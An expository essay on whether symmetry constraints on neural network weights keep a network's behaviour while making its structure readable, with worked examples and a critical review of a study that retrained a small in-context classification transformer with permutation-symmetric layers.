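# Whether symmetry constraints on network weights preserve behaviour while exposing interpretable structure

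## What a symmetry constraint is, and what it means to preserve behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and passes the result to the next layer. The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nothing in this procedure makes the weights readable, so a network can do its task well even if its weights look like noise.

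A symmetry constraint restricts a network's weights based on a regularity in the problem. For example, the total of a shopping bill does not depend on the order of the items, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. An engineer can build such a regularity into a network by weight sharing, which forces several weights to take the same value, or push the network towards it during training. The result is a symmetric model, and the same architecture trained without the constraint is the unconstrained model.

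Symmetry constraints interest interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, because a network with fewer free parameters might have a structure that a person can follow. In one small transformer that classifies from examples, researchers made the layers symmetric and could then read the algorithm off the weights. But the constraint may also remove functions that the unconstrained model could compute. So for any symmetric model it makes sense to ask whether it can express the function in question, whether training finds that function, and whether the result is easier to analyse.

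### Groups, equivariance and invariance

Numbers placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle can be written as a list $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$. Three rotations (by 0°, 120° and 240°) and three reflections map the triangle onto itself. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses these six moves as its example of a group. A group of transformations is a set in which applying any two members in succession gives a member of the set. It also contains the transformation that does nothing and, for each member, an inverse that undoes it.

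The moves also act on the list of numbers. Rotating the triangle by 120° turns $(5, 2, 8)$ into $(8, 5, 2)$. A group action assigns each member of the group a reversible transformation of some data, such that composing two moves composes their transformations. The six moves produce all six orderings of the three corners, so the group here is the set of permutations of three coordinates.

A function $f$ is equivariant when transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way:

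$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the group.}$$

Subtracting a list's average from each of its numbers is equivariant. The list $(5, 2, 8)$ has average 5 and becomes $(0, -3, 3)$; the rotated list $(8, 5, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0, -3)$, which is the first result rotated. The group may act differently on inputs and outputs. For example, if a function reads the angle of a compass needle from a photograph, rotating the photograph moves the pixels in the input and adds an angle to the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. The sum of the three numbers is invariant because it is 15 in any order.

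If every layer of a network is equivariant, so is the whole network, because each layer passes the transformation on to the next. Whether an equivariant network must also have equivariant layers is a separate question, which researchers have studied in small ReLU networks.

### Task symmetry and parameter symmetry

The word "symmetry" has two uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. A task symmetry is a fact about the problem. The order of the items on a bill was irrelevant before anyone trained a network to add them up. A parameter symmetry is a redundancy in the weights: a change to them that leaves the network's function exactly as it was. Zhao and colleagues define it by the equation

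$$f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for all weights } \theta \text{ and all inputs } x.$$

Here the group transforms only the weights, unlike a task symmetry, where it transforms only the input.

The standard example is reordering hidden neurons, the entries of the list between two layers. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the proof in one line. Take a two-layer network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and a permutation matrix $P$. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Then

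$$W_2 P^\top \sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^\top P\, \sigma(W_1 x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x).$$

The middle step works because $\sigma$ does the same thing to every entry, so reordering before or after applying it gives the same result. Ten hidden neurons give $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ equivalent arrangements. ReLU adds a continuous redundancy, since multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A network has these redundancies even when its task has no symmetry.

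An analyst can use parameter symmetries to work out which numbers in a network's weights are meaningful. For example, an attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between tokens (the pieces a text is split into), has a query matrix $W^Q$ and a key matrix $W^K$. Zhao and colleagues point out that replacing these with $W^Q g^{-1}$ and $W^K g^\top$, for any invertible matrix $g$, doesn't change what the head does, so a single entry of $W^Q$ has no meaning by itself. The product $W^Q (W^K)^\top$, called the QK matrix, stays the same and determines which tokens the head attends to. The product of the value and output matrices, called the OV matrix, likewise determines what the head copies.

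Weights are identifiable up to the known parameter symmetries when those symmetries account for all the ways different weights can give the same function. Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the function computed by a network that uses the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU determines the network's weights up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. In ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling don't account for every case. For example, the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$ outputs zero everywhere both for $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and for $(0, -1)$, but neither operation turns one pair into the other.

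Lim and colleagues removed the parameter symmetries that ordinary networks have, which is in a sense the opposite of constraining the weights to respect a task symmetry. In their more successful design, they fixed some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values before training, in a different pattern for every neuron, so that no two neurons were interchangeable. They then trained pairs of networks independently, averaged each pair's weights, and measured how far the error of the averaged network exceeded the mean error of the pair. Ordinary networks do badly on this test because neuron 17 in one may do the same job as neuron 40 in the other. For a wide image classifier on CIFAR-10, the excess was 2.640 for ordinary networks, 0.509 for ordinary networks whose neurons had first been matched by an algorithm, and 0.031 for the asymmetric networks without matching. At the normal width,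 the asymmetric networks still had an excess of 0.934, with a large spread, so the effect depends on the architecture.

This result concerned the geometry of training, and Lim and colleagues did not explore interpretability in any depth, but one of their side observations is relevant to it. The trained asymmetric networks were often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary ones are, so removing the redundancy did not make separate training runs arrive at the same weights.

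### From nine free numbers to two

Consider one linear layer with three inputs and three outputs. Without a constraint it is a 3×3 matrix $M$ with nine free numbers. Now demand permutation equivariance: reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way. In matrix terms, $M$ must commute with every permutation matrix, $MP = PM$. Entry by entry, this says

$$M_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)} = M_{ij} \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

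Some permutation takes position 1 to any position one likes, so all the diagonal entries are equal. Some permutation takes the pair $(1, 2)$ to any other pair of distinct positions, so all the off-diagonal entries are equal too. Call the off-diagonal value $b$ and the diagonal value $a + b$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a+b & b & b \\ b & a+b & b \\ b & b & a+b \end{pmatrix} = aI + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

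where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is the column of ones, so that $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is the matrix full of ones. Conversely, every matrix of this form commutes with all permutations, since reordering the rows or columns of a matrix full of ones changes nothing. Nine free numbers have become two, and the argument is the same for lists of any length from two upwards. Zaheer and colleagues proved the result for neural network layers in *Deep Sets* (2017), which introduced an architecture for data that come as unordered sets.

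*Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024) gives a second way to get the two numbers, which generalises better to other groups. This method splits the list into its average and its deviations from the average. Permutations leave the average unchanged and mix the deviations only among themselves, and neither part splits further into parts that permutations keep separate. Parts that cannot be split further in this way are called irreducible representations of the group. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant matrix cannot mix these two parts and can only multiply each by a number. For $M$, the multipliers are $a + nb$ on the average and $a$ on the deviations, where $n$ is the length of the list. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, $M$ multiplies the average of $(5, 2, 8)$ by 5 and its deviations by 2, which gives $(25, 19, 31)$.

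This layer is easy to read because it can only rescale the average and the deviations from it. No choice of $a$ and $b$ lets it subtract the number at one particular corner from the number at another, but a task that doesn't depend on order doesn't need that ability.

Larger symmetric layers keep the form but not necessarily the readability. When each element of the set is a vector of $d$ features, *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the general equivariant layer as

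$$L(X)_i = L_1(x_i) + L_2\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big),$$

with two arbitrary $d \times d$ matrices. A hundred elements with ten features each need 200 free numbers where an unconstrained layer needs a million. Those 200, however, sit in two matrices about which the symmetry has nothing further to say. On expressiveness the news is good. According to the same source, several groups of researchers have proved that deep networks of such layers can approximate any invariant function, and any equivariant one, to any accuracy. That is a guarantee for networks as large as one pleases. It does not cover a network of a given size.

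Two of the small layers stacked together also make clear how a task symmetry and a parameter symmetry can live in the same network. Multiplying them out gives

$$(a_2 I + b_2 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)(a_1 I + b_1 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top) = a_1 a_2\, I + (a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1 + n\, b_1 b_2)\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Every layer respects the task's symmetry under reordering, but four weights now describe a function that two numbers determine. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the other changes all four (unless some are zero) without changing the function, so the constraint has not made the weights identifiable.

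### Group averaging, and constraints by training

Tying weights requires access to the inside of the network. Group averaging needs only the ability to run it. Given any function $f$ and a finite group $G$ with $|G|$ members, define

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x).$$

To compute $\bar f(x)$, we transform $x$ by every group element, apply $f$ to each copy, undo the transformation on each output, and average the results. For an invariant output there is nothing to undo, so the $g^{-1}$ drops out. To check that $\bar f$ is equivariant, we evaluate it at $h \cdot x$ and substitute $k = gh$. Then $g^{-1} = hk^{-1}$, so $h$ factors out of the sum, giving $\bar f(h \cdot x) = h \cdot \bar f(x)$.

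Averaging a matrix over the six permutations replaces each diagonal entry by the mean of the diagonal and each off-diagonal entry by the mean of the off-diagonal ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix is $2I + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. It maps the input $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(3, 1, 1)$, whereas the old matrix mapped it to $(2, 0, 3)$. Averaging therefore changes the outputs unless the function was already equivariant.

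Group averaging need not make the predictions worse. Suppose the task has the symmetry, so that transformed examples are as likely as the originals, and the error measure is convex and does not change when prediction and answer are transformed together, as with squared error. Then the error of the average is at most the average of the errors. Every term in that average has the same expected error as $f$, so $\bar f$ is on average at least as good as $f$. But averaging takes one run for each ordering of the items, so three items need six runs and twenty need more than $2 \times 10^{18}$. It also does little for interpretability. The result is still the original network, run many times with all its original weights, so end-to-end symmetry alone does not make the internals simpler.

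Training can also impose a constraint. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to make a network order-invariant. The first adds a penalty to the training error, proportional to the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(g \cdot x)$ summed over permutations $g$. The second builds the network as $f_2\big(\sum_i f_1(x_i)\big)$, where the sum makes order-dependence impossible. The penalty works with any architecture but doesn't guarantee order-invariance on inputs unlike the training examples. The paper's controlled experiments tested a different kind of constraint. As expected, constraints in the training error held approximately and near the training data, while constraints in the architecture held everywhere.

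### Four claims under one phrase

A claim that a symmetric model preserves the behaviour of an unconstrained one may mean that the symmetric model can express the same function. Weights that do so would then exist, but training may never find them. Lim and colleagues give a mild example of this gap. They proved that their asymmetric networks can still approximate any target function as long as the number of fixed weights stays small relative to the width, but they also observed that these networks can take longer to train.

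More often the claim is that the two models reach the same accuracy, but models with the same accuracy can behave differently. Two classifiers that each get 90 out of 100 images right may disagree on 20 of them. Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme case, a linear network whose training error depends only on the inner products between pairs of its outputs. Rotating its weight matrix rotates every output vector without changing the error.

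A stronger claim is that the models give the same output on each input. Checking this requires comparing their outputs one by one on inputs not used in training. Their sensitivities, meaning how the output responds to a small change in the input, are also worth comparing. For example, the functions $x$ and $x + \sin(2\pi x)$ agree at every whole number, so comparing outputs there would not distinguish them, even though their slopes at those points are 1 and about 7.3. "Behavioural agreement" here means that both outputs and sensitivities match.

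An unconstrained network trained on a symmetric task is usually only roughly symmetric, so an exactly symmetric model cannot agree with it on every input. Perfect agreement would not be desirable anyway, because the symmetric model may be right where the two differ. It is more useful to compare their disagreement with, say, the disagreement between two unconstrained models from separate training runs.

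The strongest claim is that the symmetric model computes its outputs in the same way as the original. Identical outputs do not establish this. For example, the absolute value of $x$ equals both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$. Changing the sign of $x$ swaps the two terms of the first expression, but in the second only the total is symmetric. An analyst who understood the first expression would describe the function correctly but would be wrong about how a network that used the second computes it.

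How much this matters depends on what the symmetric model is for. If it will replace the unconstrained model, matching or better accuracy may be enough, and its own weights are the ones that need explaining. If it is meant to explain a network already in use, we need evidence about the internal computation. I think much of the confusion arises because people easily mistake an interpretable replacement for an explanation of the original network.

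### Testing whether a model is easier to analyse

The simplest test is to count free numbers. In the example above, nine became two, which are easier to inspect. But parameter symmetries inflate the count, as with the stacked layers whose four weights amount to two. A small count also doesn't guarantee understanding. The rule $x \to rx(1-x)$ has one free number, $r$, and for some values of $r$ its long-run behaviour is practically unpredictable without running it.

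A better test is whether someone can write a closed formula that reproduces the outputs. For the symmetric 3×3 layer, one input is enough to find it. The input $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $(a+b,\, b,\, b)$, which determines $a$ and $b$ and therefore the output for every other input. The formula must also hold on inputs the analyst did not use to find it, since otherwise it only summarizes the data.

The most demanding test is to predict what the model will do on a new task. Suppose the layer has learned to subtract the average from lists of three numbers, so its weights are $a = 1$ and $b = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. A reader can predict from these weights that the same rule, applied to five numbers, will wrongly subtract five thirds of the average. This error can't be predicted from the layer's perfect accuracy on lists of three.

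Barbiero and colleagues propose a similar division in their Standard Interpretable Model, a general theory of what makes a model interpretable for a given user. In their scheme, mathematics can refute a claim that a model satisfies a constraint, benchmarks can refute a claim that a constrained model cannot do a task, and user studies can refute a claim that people can predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

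They also ran a small experiment on whether a good fit is a sign of readability. They gave data points random scores in place of a person's judgement of how far a concept applies, such as how round an object is, and compared three networks. The first was trained only to fit the scores, the second had an extra training penalty for getting the order of two points wrong, and the third had the ordering constraint in its architecture. The first network had the lowest average error but reversed the scores' ordering most often, and the third reversed it least often.

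This result is convincing evidence that low error did not bring the property the researchers cared about. It is weaker evidence for their alternative, since a network built to preserve an ordering was always likely to score best on a measure of preserved ordering. Barbiero and colleagues also use "symmetry" more loosely than the definition of a group allows. Their ordering condition concerns transformations that increase a concept's score. The identity transformation leaves the score unchanged, so the set excludes it, but every group must contain an identity. Their conclusions therefore do not automatically carry over to permutations and rotations.

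The same caution applies to their larger claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They trained small language models, of roughly 4 to 10 million parameters, on simple stories. Forcing every prediction through 623 labelled concepts raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, to more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second, less restricted path around the concepts closed most of the gap. In their own design, interventions on the concepts also kept most of their effect on the output. That is an achievement, but people can't read the second path, which restored the performance.

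## A transformer that classifies from examples, retrained with symmetric layers

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and disagree about what procedure a network runs on the examples. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Dynamics for In-Context Classification in Transformers*, studied a transformer small enough that the question might have an exact answer. They retrained it with layers that respect the symmetries of its task, and the new weights were so regular that each layer's update could be written in two lines. They also claim that the ordinary network, whose weights look like noise, runs the same algorithm, but this is much harder to establish.

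### The task and the network

Each prompt is a separate classification problem. The researchers pick three random directions in a seven-dimensional space, one for each class, and draw 64 points whose seven coordinates, the features, follow a standard normal distribution. Each point belongs to the class whose direction has the largest inner product with it. The prompt contains the 64 points with their labels and one unlabelled point, the query, which the network has to classify. The three directions never appear in the prompt and change every time, so the weights can't store the answer. The classes have no gap between them, so some points lie very close to a boundary.

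Each token is a list of ten numbers, seven features followed by three label entries. An example of class 2 has the label $(0, 1, 0)$ and the query has $(0, 0, 0)$. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$, one layer computes

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z_\ell W_{QK} Z_\ell^\top + M\big)\, Z_\ell W_{OV}.$$

The QK matrix gives a score to every pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates a token's scores and divides them by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of the tokens it attends to, multiplied by the OV matrix. The term $M$ sets every score for attending to the query to minus infinity, so no token, including the query itself, attends to the query. After the last layer, the query's three label entries are the scores for the three classes.

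Lutz and colleagues simplified the transformer to keep its mechanism tractable. It has only one attention head per layer and leaves out the standard normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, and MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function to one token at a time.

The network trained on 8,192 new prompts at each of 20,000 steps, about 164 million in all, so it had no fixed training set to memorise. The baselines were logistic regression and a support vector machine, two standard methods that fit a new linear classifier to each prompt. Transformers with two, four and eight layers were competitive with both and improved with depth. In the unconstrained networks, though, the QK and OV matrices showed little visible structure.

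### Random permutations inside each layer

The task has three symmetries. Reordering the seven features in the same way for every point does not change the query's correct class. Renaming the classes renames the answer in the same way. Reordering the examples does not change the correct class either, and attention already has this symmetry because it ignores token order. Ordinary training does not enforce the other two.

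To enforce them, Lutz and colleagues permute the coordinates on the way into each attention layer and undo the permutation on the way out:

$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top.$$

The matrix $P_\ell$ reorders the seven feature coordinates among themselves and the three label coordinates among themselves. During training, the researchers draw a new $P_\ell$ for every layer and every prompt.

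A fixed permutation would have no effect on what the network can learn. Substituting $ZP$ into the attention formula gives

$$\mathrm{Attn}(ZP)P^\top = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z\,(P W_{QK} P^\top)\,Z^\top + M\big)\, Z\,(P W_{OV} P^\top),$$

which is an ordinary attention layer with the matrices $PW_{QK}P^\top$ and $PW_{OV}P^\top$. Training could reach any function it could reach before by storing the weights in a different order.

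With a random permutation for each prompt, the same weights have to work in all $7! \times 3! = 30{,}240$ arrangements. Coordinate 4 may hold the second feature in one prompt and the sixth in the next. If a layer treats coordinate 4 specially, its output varies with the permutation, which lowers accuracy. Training can prevent this by finding weights that commute with every permutation, so that $PWP^\top = W$.

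Lutz and colleagues describe this as symmetry by construction, which is true only while the permutations are in place. During that time, a layer treats all orderings alike on average, whatever its weights. They removed the permutations after training, so the layer's symmetry then depends on its learned weights, which they report approximately commute with the permutations. Tying the weights, as in the equivariant layers of *Deep Sets*, would have made the symmetry exact.

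### How closely the two networks agree

The comparison between the symmetric and unconstrained networks used 2,048 prompts and three measurements. The first is the probability that a network gives to the correct class. The second, the query gradient, measures how each of the three class scores responds to a small change in each of the query's seven features. These 21 numbers describe the decision boundary near the query. The third, context influence, measures how strongly each class score responds to a small change in each example. Its 192 numbers show which examples the prediction depends on.

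Averaged over ten training runs, the rank correlation between symmetric and unconstrained networks on the same prompt was above 0.95 for the query gradient and about 0.8 for context influence. The lower figure is less worrying because Lutz and colleagues found that unconstrained networks from different training runs agreed with each other about as closely. When they gave one network two different prompts, the correlation was near zero, so the high values don't come from the architecture alone.

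The probabilities from the two kinds of network also agreed closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match) after averaging over five training runs of each kind. Averaging removes differences caused by the random starting weights, so this figure compares the two training methods and is higher than it would be for two individual networks. The researchers also varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the number of examples from 8 to 40, the number of features from 6 to 18 and the gap between the classes from 0 to 1. The accuracy curves of the two kinds of network were indistinguishable throughout.

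The symmetric network can express a good solution, and training finds it with no visible loss of accuracy. The tests are incomplete evidence about the algorithm, because any good classifier given the same prompt will put its boundary in roughly the same place, so its query gradients will point in roughly the same directions. The control with two different prompts doesn't address this. A better control would compare the transformer with a different algorithm, such as logistic regression, on the same prompt. If logistic regression also reached a correlation of 0.95, query gradients would not distinguish the algorithms. Context influence is probably more informative, because a support vector machine depends mainly on examples near the boundary, while a similarity-based method depends on examples near the query.

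### From 100 numbers to three

Each QK or OV matrix has $10 \times 10 = 100$ entries. Lutz and colleagues do not work out how many free numbers the symmetry should leave, but the count takes only a few lines. A matrix that commutes with all the permutations splits into four blocks:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} aI_7 + b\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top & c\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \\ e\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top & f I_3 + g\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

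The two square blocks have the same form as the 3×3 layer worked out earlier. By the same argument, all the entries within each off-diagonal block are equal, which leaves six independent numbers.

The task has more symmetry than the researchers imposed. The points follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, and the class directions are uniform on a sphere, so rotating all the points together gives an equally likely prompt with the same answer. A feature block that commutes with every rotation can't contain $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, because that matrix singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which most rotations move. The off-diagonal blocks single out the same direction, so rotation symmetry forces $b = c = e = 0$ and leaves three numbers.

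Lutz and colleagues found that three nonzero numbers were enough to describe each matrix in the trained networks. They sorted the entries of each matrix into four groups: the diagonal of the feature block, the diagonal of the label block, the rest of the label block, and everything else. They then replaced every entry with the value of its group, which was zero for the last group, and the symmetric network kept essentially all of its accuracy. The permutation symmetry allowed six numbers, so training itself set the other three to zero.

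*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests why. It uses the rotation symmetry of the points and the sign symmetry of the labels to reduce the analysis of training to two numbers. One sharpens the ranking of the examples by their similarity to the query, and the other suppresses attention to the query itself. The weights in that proof start at zero, which is symmetric, so gradient steps on a symmetric task introduce no asymmetry. The networks that Lutz and colleagues trained start from small random numbers, which are not symmetric. In the unconstrained networks, nothing in particular pushes training to remove this initial asymmetry as long as it does little harm, and the permutations add that pressure.

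In the notation of Lutz and colleagues, the three numbers are $\alpha$ for the features, $\gamma$ for the labels and $\delta$ for the background of the label block:

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} \alpha I_7 & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma\,(I_3 + \delta\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top) \end{pmatrix}.$$

A network with these simplified matrices agreed with the unconstrained one about as well as the full symmetric network did. The trained values of $\delta$ were close to $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the researchers fixed $\delta$ at exactly $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. With this value, the label block subtracts the average from a label before using it. The agreement then fell from an $R^2$ of about 0.96 to about 0.9, a drop the researchers call modest.

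The drop is odd because $\delta$ cannot affect the predictions on these prompts. The entries of each example's label initially add up to 1, and the updates keep these sums equal across examples. In the QK matrix, $\delta$ therefore adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the OV matrix, it adds the same amount to all three label entries of every token, which changes neither the attention weights nor the final probabilities. The fall to 0.9 must have another cause, perhaps in how the researchers fitted the remaining numbers. In parameter-symmetry terms, $\delta$ is redundant, so only two numbers per matrix matter, or four per layer, compared with 200 in the two unconstrained matrices.

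### One step of the algorithm

Let $\bar y$ stand for a label with its average subtracted. With $\delta = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is a weighted sum of how similar their features are and how well their labels agree. The attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, x_i \cdot x_j + \gamma\, \bar y_i \cdot \bar y_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\alpha\, x_i \cdot x_m + \gamma\, \bar y_i \cdot \bar y_m)},$$

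where $j$ and $m$ run over the examples only. The OV matrix has its own two numbers, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$, and the layer becomes

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha' \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \gamma' \sum_j a_{ij}\, \bar y_j.$$

These are the two lines. Each layer has its own four values, and the same attention weights update both features and labels.

A toy prompt with two features and two classes shows what a layer does. Examples $A_1$ at $(2, 0)$ and $A_2$ at $(0, 1)$ belong to class A, with label $(1, 0)$. Example $B$ at $(-1, 1)$ has label $(0, 1)$, and the query is at $(1, 0)$. The values $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 2$, $\alpha' = 0.5$ and $\gamma' = 1$ are chosen for convenience, not learned in training. Subtracting the average turns the labels into $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for A and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for B, so the label term adds 1 to the score between two examples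 if they share a class and subtracts 1 if they don't.

The query has no label yet, so its scores depend on features alone. Its inner products with the three examples are 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and dividing by the total gives attention weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The weighted average of the examples' features is $(1.65, 0.16)$, and half of that moves the query to $(1.82, 0.08)$. The weighted average of the labels is $(0.46, -0.46)$, which already favours class A. All tokens update at the same time:

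| Token | Features before | Attention to $A_1$, $A_2$, $B$ | Features after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | (2, 0) | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 | (2.98, 0.01) | (1.50, −0.50) |
| $A_2$ | (0, 1) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | (0.20, 1.38) | (1.41, −0.41) |
| $B$ | (−1, 1) | 0.002, 0.047, 0.950 | (−1.47, 1.50) | (−0.45, 1.45) |
| Query | (1, 0) | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | (1.82, 0.08) | (0.46, −0.46) |

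The row for $A_2$ shows the effect of the labels. By features alone, $A_2$ is as similar to $B$ as it is to itself, and it would give each 42% of its attention. The label term cuts $B$'s share to 9%. In the next layer, the query has a provisional label, and its attention to $B$ falls from 4% to about 1 in 100,000.

### Clustering, and a theorem about margins

Lutz and colleagues compare the update to mean shift, a classical clustering method that repeatedly moves every point to a weighted average of its neighbours until the points form clusters. Their version also uses the labels, so two examples of the same class can attract each other even when they are far apart.

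The comparison with mean shift is loose because mean shift replaces a point with the average, while this layer adds part of the average to the point. The points therefore also drift outwards, and the update brings their directions together more than their positions. In the toy prompt, the two A examples finish farther apart than they started, at a distance of 3.1 instead of 2.2, although the angle between them narrows from 90° to about 82°. The researchers seem to have become more cautious about calling the update mean shift. An earlier abstract, titled *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier*, presented the dynamics as an implementation of label-aware mean shift. The final conference abstract, titled *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, describes "a geometry-driven algorithmic motif" that "can" provably amplify class separation.

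The proof covers a limiting case where $\gamma$ is much larger than $\alpha$. Labels then dominate the attention between examples, so each example averages only over its own class. No example crosses a class boundary, and the class centres move apart along the directions that separate them. The query starts without a label, so the algorithm has to identify its class from its features. If $\alpha$ were zero, the query would attend to all examples equally and wouldn't move toward any particular class, so the algorithm needs both terms.

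For the query, the theorem uses a margin $\Delta_0$. This is the query's smallest inner product with any example of the correct class, minus its largest with any example of another class. A second margin, $\Gamma_0$, does the same for the examples: it is the smallest inner product within the correct class minus the largest between that class and the others. Both must be positive. Writing $\widetilde\Delta_0$ for the smaller of the two and $K$ for the number of classes, the theorem also requires

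$$\alpha \Delta_0 \ge \log K + \log\!\big(1 + 2/\widetilde\Delta_0\big).$$

Then the query's margin after $\ell$ layers is at least $\Delta_0 (1 + \alpha')^\ell$, and the correct class's lead in the query's label also grows exponentially after an initial period. The proof is by induction. If the query already leans towards the correct class, most of its attention goes to that class, and the resulting update makes it lean further, which concentrates the attention even more.

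These conditions are demanding. With three classes and both margins equal to 0.1, $\alpha$ must be at least 41. More seriously, the training task almost always violates them. With 64 normally distributed points and no gap between the classes, some examples of the same class will be more than a right angle apart, and some neighbours across a boundary will be nearly parallel. The theorem also assumes fixed values of the four numbers, chosen for the analysis. It shows that the family of updates contains a working classifier for well-separated data, but experiments are needed to determine whether the trained values work for the same reason.

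### Retraining on other tasks

Lutz and colleagues took three predictions from the clustering picture and retrained both kinds of network to test them. One was that averaging over many examples should make the algorithm robust to wrong labels. To test this, they replaced each label with a random wrong one with probability 30%. The transformer was about as accurate as logistic regression and the support vector machine, and the symmetric weights had the same block pattern as before.

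In another task, each class had a random centre and every point belonged to the class with the nearest centre, which divides the space into Voronoi cells. With five classes, the transformer beat both a classifier that copies the nearest example's label and one that takes a vote among the nearest five examples. Symmetric and unconstrained networks agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.95, and the pattern in the weights reappeared.

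If points move with their neighbours, unlabelled examples should help by showing where the clusters are. To test this, the researchers created clusters by shifting every point slightly towards its class direction, then gave the network eight labelled examples plus 0, 8, 24 or 120 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from about 72% to over 85%. The support vector machine stayed near 75%, because supervised methods can't use unlabelled points. When the researchers replaced the unlabelled points with random noise, the transformer only matched the support vector machine, so the gain came from the points' positions. Label spreading, a standard method for partly labelled data, did worse than the supervised methods, although the researchers note that such methods are fragile on high-dimensional data without careful tuning. In this experiment, the symmetric and unconstrained networks agreed with an $R^2$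 of 0.92.

The gain from unlabelled points is good evidence for the clustering picture because the gain could have been absent. The recurring weight pattern is weaker evidence, because the random permutations push every network towards the same six-number form whatever the task, and the rotation symmetry shared by all of these tasks explains the remaining zeros. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a study of transformers that predict the next token from earlier occurrences of the same context, makes a similar argument. It proves that training on a task that treats all tokens alike gives permutation-invariant blocks in the matrix that compares tokens, and it warns against concluding that every trained transformer must use the resulting estimator. The values of the four numbers in each layer could still differ between the tasks of Lutz and colleagues, and they did. "The same algorithm"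 here therefore means the same family of updates with different settings. That family includes updates with a negative $\alpha'$, which would push similar points apart.

The researchers also ran the recursion with hand-chosen settings on two-dimensional data. It separated concentric rings, which surprised them. They found no setting that reliably separated two intertwined spirals, probably because the two classes have almost the same centre and a point's nearest neighbours often lie on the other spiral.

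### Whether the ordinary network runs the same algorithm

Lutz and colleagues call the symmetric network a "faithful proxy" for the unconstrained one, meaning that enforcing the symmetry changes how the weights represent the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. But they trained the two networks separately, from random starting weights, and compared their behaviour, rather than converting one network into the other.

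All three of their measurements come from the network's output, so networks that match on them could still work differently, as with the two formulas for the absolute value. One network might move the query's features towards a cluster over several layers and read off the label at the end, while another might leave the features in place and add a little to the label in every layer. Lutz and colleagues respond that the symmetric networks differ from the unconstrained ones no more than the unconstrained ones differ from each other, and that only by coincidence would a different algorithm match so well in its outputs, decision boundary and use of the examples. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the unconstrained networks all use the same algorithm, and these tests might not reveal a difference if there were one.

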